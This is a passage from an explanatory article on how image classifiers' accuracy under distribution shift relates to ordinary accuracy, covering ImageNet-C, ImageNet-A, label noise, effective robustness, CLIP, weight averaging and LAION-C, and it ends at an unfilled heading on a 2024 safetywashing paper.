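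In one of their simulations, most directions are wide, with a variance of 1/2, a few are narrow, with a variance of 1/200, and noise adds 1/8 to the variance of each. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on ordinary data, but one uses only a wide direction and the other only a narrow one. By the formula, noise lowers the first to about 87% and the second to about 60%, because the noise variance is 25 times the narrow direction's own variance. In the simulation, the classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on large weights held up best under noise.

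Photographs are stretched in this sense because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. They vary a lot in their broad areas of light and dark and much less in their fine grain. Independent noise adds the same amount of variation to both, and it probably does more harm to networks that rely on fine texture.

The model also predicts that the line should return if the noise has the same covariance as the data, up to a constant factor, because the ratio is then the same for every classifier. When Miller and colleagues used such noise on CIFAR-10, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Baek and colleagues repeated the experiment using agreement between networks instead of accuracy and saw the same improvement.

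This is good evidence that covariance matters, but the model only covers linear classifiers and artificial data, and Miller and colleagues say that it cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line. Among the shifts tested in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), the correlations are weakest for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. The paper reports stronger correlations for networks that adapt while processing the shifted images.

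The cloud model also shows how far a deliberate attack can move a classifier off the line. In the simulation, which uses 100,000-dimensional data, moving the class centres in a random direction typically changes a classifier's probit accuracy by about 0.05. A move only 3% as long, in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, lowers it by about 0.47, which would reduce an accuracy of 80% to 64%. Deliberate attacks also sharply reduce the accuracy of real networks. By 2021, researchers could train CIFAR-10 networks that were 91% accurate on ordinary pictures and about 65% accurate under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Networks not trained to resist attacks were between 0% and 10% accurate under the same attack.

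### Shared mistakes and the bend in ImageNet-A

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed a different explanation in *Why Do Classifier Accuracies Show Linear Trends under Distribution Shift?* (2020). It starts from how similar the models are to each other and needs no assumption about the shape of the data. For any two classifiers $f$ and $g$,

$$\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g) = \mathbb{P}(f \text{ right},\, g \text{ wrong}) - \mathbb{P}(f \text{ wrong},\, g \text{ right}).$$

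Pictures that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, cancel out in the difference between their accuracies. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, Mania and Sra's condition is that the probabilities of certain joint errors change little under the shift. If so, accuracies on the two test sets fall roughly on a line.

Suppose that on the ordinary pictures, $f$ and $g$ are both right 78% of the time, only $f$ is right 12% of the time, and only $g$ is right 2% of the time. Their accuracies are then 90% and 80%. Now suppose that the shifted set is harder, so that both are right on only 66%, while the 12% and the 2% stay the same. The accuracies fall to 78% and 68%, a loss of 12 points each, and the gap stays at 10. Accuracy can therefore drop a lot while the ranking remains stable, as on ImageNet-V2.

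Mania and Sra checked their condition on rebuilt test sets. Miller and colleagues left open whether it can also identify the shifts that produce a line. The condition does help explain ImageNet-A, whose creators deliberately changed the joint errors.

ImageNet-A's images were filtered using ResNet-50. Networks with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to zero on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate networks rise steeply. A single line does not fit this pattern, so Taori and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy.

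The bend follows from the filtering, provided that networks make similar mistakes. Suppose the filtering network gets 75% of a pool of pictures right and, for simplicity, that every weaker network's correct answers lie within that 75%. The filter deletes all of these pictures, so networks that score 60% and 70% on the pool both score 0% on what remains. A better network that gets 80% of the pool right, including the same 75%, correctly classifies 5 of the remaining 25 percentage points, so it scores 20% on the filtered set. Above the bend, each additional point of accuracy on the pool adds four points on the filtered set.

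Real networks are not nested this neatly, so the low scores are a little above zero. But if networks made their mistakes independently, there would be no bend, because a network that got 70% of the pool right would also get 70% of the filtered pictures right. DenseNet-121 gets only around 2% of them right, so the mistakes are far from independent.

Despite the bend, ImageNet-A scores still depend on ordinary accuracy, and strongly so among networks better than ResNet-50. The 97.9% correlation that Ren and colleagues later reported is a rank correlation, which a bend does not lower as long as the order of the models stays the same. However, the bend makes the size of a gain hard to interpret. A moderate improvement in general accuracy could produce a rise from 2% to 20% on ImageNet-A, even though such a rise looks like a breakthrough in robustness.

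Miller and colleagues also noticed that very weak models, such as random forests trained on raw pixels, deviate from the line on ObjectNet and on one of the two sets of video frames. Neither dataset was filtered through ResNet-50, so these deviations must have a different explanation, which they left unresolved.

### Noisy labels and the wrong line

In the exceptions so far, ordinary accuracy is either a poor predictor of shifted accuracy or related to it by a curve instead of a straight line. A gain in one can also come with a loss in the other.

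Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in two experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. The first used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to decide whether each digit is below 5. They gave each digit a colour that partly predicted its label, then replaced some labels with wrong ones. They trained networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on data with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, the networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the shifted test. When many were wrong, the networks that did better on the training distribution did worse on the shifted test.

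The second experiment used satellite images in which the geographic region partly predicts the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks. In the noisy version, the label noise probability was 0.5.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect (early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller networks) | Positive, but weaker |

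A misleading cue such as region is thus not enough to reverse the relation. The networks also have to memorise wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues explain this for a linear classifier. Some features carry the signal, and the rest are nuisance features, which are unrelated to the correct label. To memorise a mislabelled example, the classifier needs some way to tell it apart from correctly labelled ones, and the nuisance features provide it. The classifier therefore ends up with many small weights on the nuisance features, which should have none. These weights do little harm on new data from the same source, because the nuisance features there do not lean systematically in either direction. A shift can make them lean in one direction, and the weights can then do more harm.

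Their theorem puts a lower limit on how often such a shift flips a correct answer. Let $n$ be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and let their weights have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$. Let $\gamma$ be the average amount by which the shift pushes these features in the harmful direction (weighted by the size of their weights), $\sigma$ the size of the random variation in the shift, and $C$ the largest margin by which the classifier gets any example right. If the combined push $\tau\gamma n$ is at least as large as $C$, the probability that the shift flips the answer is at least

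$$1-e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2} .$$

The combined push from the nuisance features grows in proportion to $n$, while their random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ and the margin $C$ stays fixed. With $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, the theorem guarantees a flip in at least 22% of cases for 50 nuisance features and about 99% for 100.

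More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier needs more nuisance features to memorise them. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, more data always raised ordinary accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered accuracy under shift. Scale alone may therefore not bring robustness, although the conditions for this failure are demanding. A label noise probability of 0.5 is far higher than is likely in a carefully labelled collection, and the shift has to push against the classifier's weights. The straight-line relation on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 suggests that these conditions do not usually occur together there.

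### Inverse relations and the choice of models

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) claimed more broadly, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that reversals occur even without deliberately corrupted labels, and that the usual way of choosing models hides them. According to the summary in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a more diverse selection of models reveals patterns other than a strong positive correlation on a fraction of real datasets.

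The choice of models could affect whether the straight-line relation appears. Suppose that cows usually stand on grass in the training pictures but often do not in the shifted ones. A network that uses the grass will do better on the ordinary test and worse on the shifted one. If a survey includes only networks trained for the highest ordinary accuracy, they will all use the grass to about the same degree, so the remaining differences between them will be in general skill, which produces a rising line. The reversal appears only if the survey also includes networks that don't use the grass, and selecting by ordinary accuracy removes those first.

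The lines are still informative about the models people usually build, but they are weaker evidence about what a training method could achieve if its designers gave up some ordinary accuracy.

### Reversals inside an average

The relation can also be positive on a whole test set but negative on a large part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. An optimiser then picked a subset of a given size on which the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was as low as possible. Finally, they measured the correlation again on models that had not been used to pick the subset.

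The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shift | Shifted examples | Largest reversing subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects) | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
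| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, so the positive trend must come largely from the remaining 23%. The subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs (68% against 61%) and nearly the same share of healthy X-rays (39% against 38%). In the wildlife set, the selected pictures tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones showed animals in the centre of the frame in daylight.

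An optimiser choosing from tens of thousands of examples can find strange subsets, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method is unlikely to be just collecting hard or mislabelled pictures. The reversal on chest X-rays weakened but persisted when the models used for selection and the models used for checking came from different architecture families. I find this convincing evidence that better models fail systematically on certain groups of cases. The average over all shifted examples still improves, and the subset exists only by selection, so somebody who deploys such a model should not expect worse results overall on this evidence. The preprint calls the positive correlation "often" an artifact of pooling different examples, but the conference version by Salaudeen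 and colleagues makes the milder claim that it "can be" one.

When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without any training on the task, by contrast, the correlations on the selected subsets stayed positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models weren't trained for the task on either the original or the shifted data, so both may count as shifted for them. Or they may have seen the public datasets during pretraining, in which case neither does.

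Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out when a shifted test can reveal whether a model relies on unstable cues, such as the grass behind the cow. Tests that meet their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation with ordinary accuracy, but most of the leading benchmarks do. They infer that these benchmarks are unsuitable for detecting reliance on unstable cues. This partly supports the critics of robustness scores, but only for one kind of robustness. A test in fog can follow the line and still correctly measure how a model performs in fog.

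### Which corruptions follow the line

On corruption tests, whether the straight-line relation holds depends on the type of corruption. Of the 19 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version, Miller and colleagues found clean lines for eight, each with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 or more: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and colour saturation. Gaussian noise is among the worst fits, and several other corruptions show no linear trend.

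Six of the eight belong to the 15 corruptions that make up the mean corruption error. The score therefore averages corruptions under which ordinary accuracy almost fully predicts a network's accuracy with at least one under which it predicts much less, and the average can hide that a network is unusually good or bad under noise. This problem remains on ImageNet-C despite the closer fits, because networks with the same ImageNet accuracy still differ substantially under some of its corruptions. Miller and colleagues could not explain why the two versions differ.

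The covariance explanation suggests that other kinds of independent pixel noise, such as shot noise, should behave like Gaussian noise. But defocus blur also changes the covariance of the images, by removing fine detail, and the explanation does not account for why it still follows the line.

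## How much robustness remains once accuracy is accounted for?

Ordinary accuracy explains much of a network's score on most shifted tests, so measuring robustness itself requires subtracting that part. Researchers have done this in several ways and reached different answers about how much robustness is left.

### Subtracting the clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the simplest method when they introduced ImageNet-C: they subtracted the network's error on undamaged images. If $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ is that error and the other symbols are those of the mCE formula, the relative corruption error for one type of damage is

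$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

For each of the 15 types of damage, the accuracy that the network loses is summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The relative mCE is the mean of these 15 ratios. A network that scores 100% loses as many points as AlexNet on average, and lower is better.

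Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% on clean images to 88.6%, averaged over the severities, an increase of 45.1 points. It raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. ResNet-50 makes only 80% as many errors as AlexNet on the noisy images, but its relative corruption error, the ratio of the two increases, is 104%.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
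| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by almost a quarter, while relative mCE rose slightly. The VGG networks, which came between the two, lost more accuracy under corruption than either.

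The DenseNet and ResNeXt networks, which combine more intermediate features than a ResNet does, do better than this trend. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but makes fewer errors on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy cannot fully explain robustness. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once also have a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 24.6%, but lower mCEs, at 73.3% and 73.6%.

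Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried to improve ResNet-50 directly. Evening out the contrast of each picture before classification lowered mCE from 76.7% to 74.5% and barely changed clean error. Filtering out noise raised mCE to 82.1%, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each picture improved accuracy, but robustness did not improve by more than accuracy did.

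Relative corruption error is also flawed, because a network that is inaccurate on clean pictures has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random is equally wrong on clean and damaged pictures, so its relative mCE is 0%, a better score than any network in the table gets.

A rough calculation on the probit scale avoids most of this problem. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich's published error rates, AlexNet's average accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on the 15 corruptions, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%. The losses are about 35 and 37 percentage points, or 0.97 and 0.99 in probits. The line through the two networks therefore has a slope close to 1, as one would expect if ResNet-50 had gained only in accuracy.

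### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues made the trend line itself the baseline. They fit a line to the 78 standard networks, with both accuracies on the logit scale, and let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between the network's actual shifted accuracy and this prediction:

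$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Taori and colleagues illustrate why this measure is needed with two models. Model A has 80% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. Suppose the baseline is a probit line with a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of −0.4 (invented numbers). The probit of 80% is 0.84, so the line predicts $1.1\cdot 0.84-0.4 = 0.53$ for A, or about 70% OOD accuracy. For B it predicts 1.01, or about 84%.

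| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 84% | −8 points |

A is more robust by this measure, but B gets more of the shifted images right, so B is the better choice for use on those images.

Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when somebody applies an intervention to a model $f$ and gets a new model $f'$:

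$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

Suppose a training method had turned B into A. Effective robustness would have risen by 13 points, but only because the method made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on shifted pictures would also have fallen slightly, so relative robustness would be −1 point. Taori and colleagues want both quantities to be positive.

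This happens with real models. One of their tests uses short video clips. A network labels a frame, and its accuracy under shift is based on its worst prediction among the surrounding frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, since adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was on average more accurate even on the worst frame.

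Effective robustness is less informative when ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under shift. On the tissue slides from a new hospital, where ordinary accuracy predicted little, a model can score 20 points above the trend without anyone having tried to make it robust.

### What lifted networks above the line

Taori and colleagues tested standard networks, 86 networks that used an explicit robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet set. Many of the robustness methods worked on the synthetic tests they were designed for, and several gave substantial effective robustness to image corruptions or small pixel attacks, but the methods did little for unmodified photographs from new sources.

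Taori and colleagues tested how well synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness by correlating effective robustness to synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for pixel attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained little on ImageNet-V2, so the link is probably not causal.

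Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the line on natural shifts were those with more training data, and their gains were small:

| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet with 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million pictures collected by Google | +1.1 points |
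| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.23 points |

The ResNet-101 was trained on about 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet network but gained no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. They thought that the variety or quality of the labels might matter more than the number of images, but left the question open.

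ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, is an exception to these small numbers. Extra data gave some networks, though not all, an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there. One network that combined adversarial training with layers that clean up its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so this intervention passed both tests. Robustness in these experiments thus depends a great deal on the kind of shift, and a method that does nothing for new photographs of the usual sort can still help with drawings.

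### Augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training pictures so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. It takes little extra compute and need not lower accuracy on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary pictures and pictures repainted in the style of artworks had an mCE of 69.3%, compared with 76.7% for one trained only on ordinary pictures. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 lowered mCE by about as much.

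AugMix, a method by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture. It does well on ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The score is how often a network's prediction changes, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate, so lower is better. According to a copy of the benchmark's results list on ecosyste.ms, AugMix scored 37.4% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 58.0%. The much larger ResNeXt-101 scored 43.2% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so this score does not show how much AugMix improves accuracy on corrupted images at equal clean accuracy.

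ImageNet-R provides better evidence on that point. Taori and colleagues found that AugMix combined with DeepAugment gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, one of the few large gains that did not need more data.

It is less clear how far such gains extend. Mintun and colleagues, cited in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), found that augmentations raise scores on corrupted images mainly because they resemble the corruptions in the test. That would explain why Taori and colleagues saw so little transfer to natural photographs. A network trained this way is probably more robust to the kinds of damage its designers thought of, which is still useful if its camera's images have that damage.

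### CLIP

The first large gains on several natural shifts at once came in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, which consists of one network for images and one for text. The two networks were trained on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, to give similar outputs for an image and its own text and different outputs for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, the user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a toucan", and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the task's labels.

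*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 falls by 6 points for CLIP and 12 points for most ImageNet networks.

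Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers that might explain CLIP's greater robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of captions at test time, and the training objective.

Isolating the effect of text required pictures with both captions and class labels. The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, and the text contained the class name for 94% of them. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and text, and a standard classifier on the same pictures and their labels. The CLIP models followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet networks, so text by itself had not made them robust.

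These CLIP models were weak. With the best choice of caption, they reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2. The probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted to standard networks predicts about 22% on ImageNet-V2. The comparison is therefore fair for models of this quality, but it relies on better ones also staying near the line.

In the second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, without using the captions. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as labels to train the network further. This procedure used no language model, but it matched the performance of CLIP training on the same data.

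Training set size was already an unlikely cause, because training on random subsets leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the greater diversity of its training images. Text helps indirectly, by making it possible to train on images that nobody has sorted into classes.

Later studies support this explanation. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of web images with text. The LAION models all followed the same trend, while models trained on a different source followed another. Neither source was better for every kind of image variation.

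*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted LAION's images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. On ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, CLIP models trained only on the photographs performed much more like ordinary ImageNet networks than CLIP models trained on renditions did. So a large part of CLIP's advantage on drawings comes from having drawings in its training data.

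*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's gains were mostly on natural shifts, and that CLIP generally did not improve on the corresponding standard networks on the other shifts tested. Even on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift, CLIP had effective robustness but no relative robustness. Like model A above, it held up well for its ordinary accuracy but was no better in absolute terms.

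### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Zero-shot CLIP usually has lower ImageNet accuracy than a model trained on ImageNet labels, so users often fine-tune it, which means training it further on those labels. The 2021 CLIP paper reported that the gain in effective robustness was "almost entirely gone" in the fully supervised case. ImageNet accuracy rose, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning and saw it fall almost continuously.

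*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found a smaller loss of robustness, with fine-tuned models less robust than zero-shot ones but still significantly robust. It also agrees with Fang and colleagues that CLIP trained on captioned ImageNet images is not robust.

There is a simple way to recover part of the loss. Let $\theta_0$ be the adjustable numbers (the weights) of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one. The method, called WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of them, as *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) sets out:

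$$\theta_e = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned one at $\alpha=1$. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that the averaged model was 1 to 9 points more accurate than the zero-shot model under distribution shift and kept high accuracy on the ordinary test. The method needs no extra computation in training or in use.

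It is easy to see why averaging might work when fine-tuning changes only the last layer of the network. That layer is linear, so for an input $x$

$$\theta_e^\top x = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0^\top x + \alpha\,\theta_1^\top x ,$$

and averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models make partly different mistakes, and an average can correct some of them. The same argument does not hold for a full network, where averaged weights could in principle produce nonsense. Earlier research had found, however, that two fine-tuned versions of one model can be joined by a straight path of weights along which the error stays low.

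Averaging passes both of Taori and colleagues' tests because the averaged model does better on shifted images than the model it came from, and better than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Unlike enlarging the training set, averaging was also introduced to improve robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tried both kinds of fine-tuning on CLIP models they had trained on LAION pictures. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, average effective robustness over four shifts was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and +8.3 points after averaging. The averaged models had 16.8 points of effective robustness on sketches and 13.1 on ImageNet-R, but only 1.7 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.5 on ObjectNet.

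### Which accuracy should one subtract?

Shi and colleagues' main result is an objection to effective robustness itself. The measure needs a test of ordinary accuracy, and for a network trained on ImageNet the ImageNet test is the natural choice. But CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so for CLIP that test already involves a distribution shift.

They showed how much this matters by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the shifted test, against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. When they plotted the same ImageNet-V2 scores against accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. In each comparison, the models that had not trained on the ordinary test's kind of data did worse on that test, which lowered their expected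 shifted accuracy and made them look robust.

Their solution is to use both ordinary tests at once. With $x$ for accuracy on one and $y$ for accuracy on the other, they predict the shifted accuracy with a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a fit to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Effective robustness is then the distance above or below the plane.

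| Models trained on | Average effective robustness, ImageNet as the only ordinary test | With two ordinary tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| ImageNet (in the comparison with LAION) | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |

In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION models, the fit improved most on ImageNet-R, where $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and on sketches, where it rose from 0.281 to 0.937. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models do not have greater effective robustness than standard classifiers.

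Part of this result comes from the method. The LAION models help determine the plane, so the fit tends to pull their average effective robustness toward zero, and adding a second predictor cannot make the fit worse. But these effects don't explain an $R^2$ of 0.98, or the result for models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit. For larger CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. On ImageNet-R, 7.5 points of effective robustness remained, compared with 39.8 under the old method. The averaged fine-tuned models also kept 4.7 of their 8.3 points, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that because it is unclear what training distribution an averaged model has.

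The method also requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Shi and colleagues labeled their extra test sets automatically by matching captions to class names.

The two methods suit different questions. Judging whether CLIP's training procedure generalises better than standard training requires accounting for CLIP's training data, and the answer is then close to no. Someone who needs a classifier that also works on sketches can ignore where the ability came from, because a LAION model recognises sketches better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. A safety engineer's question would be closer to the second. But the LAION model's advantage holds only for sketches and other things that are common on the web, and the rare events that worry safety researchers are also rare on the web.

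### ImageNet-C after web-scale training

The same doubt applies to the shifted tests. When Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, blur and heavy compression were mostly absent from the training pictures, but they are common in web collections. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also found that ImageNet-C was closer to LAION than their own test was, with distances of about 40 and 70 on a standard measure for comparing sets of images.

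That test, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with small patches of other pictures, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Li and colleagues designed the distortions to be too strange to be common on the web. They limited the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. Nineteen students in a laboratory classified 11,400 images in total.

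| | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G, the best model | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 (with improved training) | 81.2% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer multimodal models may do better. The best human observer beat the best vision models on mosaics but did far worse than them on patches and checkerboards. Li and colleagues think the models use scraps of background that people ignore. On this evidence, the models are robust in a way that people are not, and their failures are hard to predict from human experience.

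The distortions also leave enough of the picture for a network to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on pictures with the same six distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the patches and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics. They advise against training on the test distortions for any other purpose, for the same reason as with ImageNet-C in 2019.

Ordinary accuracy is still a good predictor of accuracy on LAION-C. Across the 16 vision networks in Li and colleagues' main list of results, the correlation between ImageNet and LAION-C accuracy is about 0.95, and one extra point on ImageNet comes with nearly 4 more points on LAION-C. The list mixes old and new networks, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can still differ considerably on LAION-C. Three networks with ImageNet accuracies of 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.6%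 scored 36.4%, 47.1% and 42.2% on LAION-C. All three had pre-training beyond the usual supervised ImageNet recipe, so differences in data, method or both could be responsible.

On ImageNet-C, the best models are now far more accurate than the networks of 2019. Li and colleagues listed 40 models with an accuracy of at least 60%, compared with about 39% for ResNet-50. On a version with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, strong models score so similarly that the test no longer separates them well. A high score there now shows that a model copes with ordinary blur, noise and compression. That is useful to know if the model will process such pictures, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles damage it has never encountered.

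Scores on ImageNet-A have also risen steeply, and the rise is again tied to gains in ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Zero-shot CLIP models score high on ImageNet-A for their ImageNet accuracy. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* lists one with 63.4% on ImageNet and 31.4% on ImageNet-A, and another with 68.3% and 50.1%, whereas a standard ResNet-50 gets 76% on ImageNet and about 2% on ImageNet-A. These CLIP models are small and date from 2021, and the best current ones very probably score much higher. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their comparison because the relationship between the two scores bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, so their two-test correction cannot be used to estimate how much of CLIP's lead on it comes from the training data.

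## What did the 2024 safetywashing paper measure, and what did it find for image models?

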